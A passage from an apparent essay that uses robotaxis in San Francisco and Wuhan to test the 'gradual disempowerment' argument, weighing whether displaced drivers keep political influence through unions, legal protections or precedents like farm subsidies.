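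Wuhan's taxi drivers faced similar competition in 2024. They complained that Baidu's cheap rides were taking their customers, and a local taxi company asked the authorities to restrict the service. The service continued until the cars stopped working in 2026. California's regulators approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August 2026, three months before they barred it from freeways. In both places, technical failures restricted robotaxis more than drivers' objections did.

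Safety is also an uncertain argument for requiring human operators by law. Waymo says its cars have had 82% fewer crashes causing injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Fortune that firm conclusions are difficult because the software changes constantly. But if the cars turn out to be much safer, supporters of the requirement will have to defend it mainly as a way to protect jobs, and passengers may be less willing to pay for it.

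### Political influence without economic need

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's political influence to weaken once institutions stop needing their work, because governments will depend less on citizens. Their critics disagree with them most on this point. Jedlička expects people to organise against the change, and Barnett thinks the law could protect people who no longer work. If drivers kept or won protections after robotaxis had taken most of their trips, that would support the critics.

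Groups can keep political influence long after their share of employment has fallen. Farmers are a small minority of workers in rich countries, yet many still receive large subsidies. However, farmers own land and produce food that everyone needs, while a driver may own only a car that loses value every year. Farmers' success is therefore weak evidence of what drivers could achieve after robotaxis replace them.

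Drivers can also gain influence through workers whom employers still need. The Teamsters have more than a million members, most of whom do not drive taxis, so politicians have reason to listen to the union even if robotaxis replace every Uber driver. Robotaxis are therefore a limited test of the disempowerment argument. Drivers might keep their protections because other workers still have leverage, or lose them only because a small trade lost a political fight, as other trades have before.

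The gradual disempowerment argument is about a time when AI replaces workers in many trades at once and few workers still have the leverage to help others. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that earlier automation took over narrow tasks and left people to move into other work. Robotaxis still fit that pattern, because a former driver can deliver food or clean the cars. It would be more informative if several trades lost work in the same place within a few years, especially if governments became less willing to protect each one.

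San Francisco may provide an early indication of whether drivers keep their influence after losing most of their work to robotaxis. If they won a new benefit after that loss, such as compensation paid by robotaxi companies, that would be evidence that they had. Keeping Proposition 22 would be weaker evidence, because its pay guarantee for California's app drivers covers only time spent on trips, so a driver who gets no trips receives nothing.
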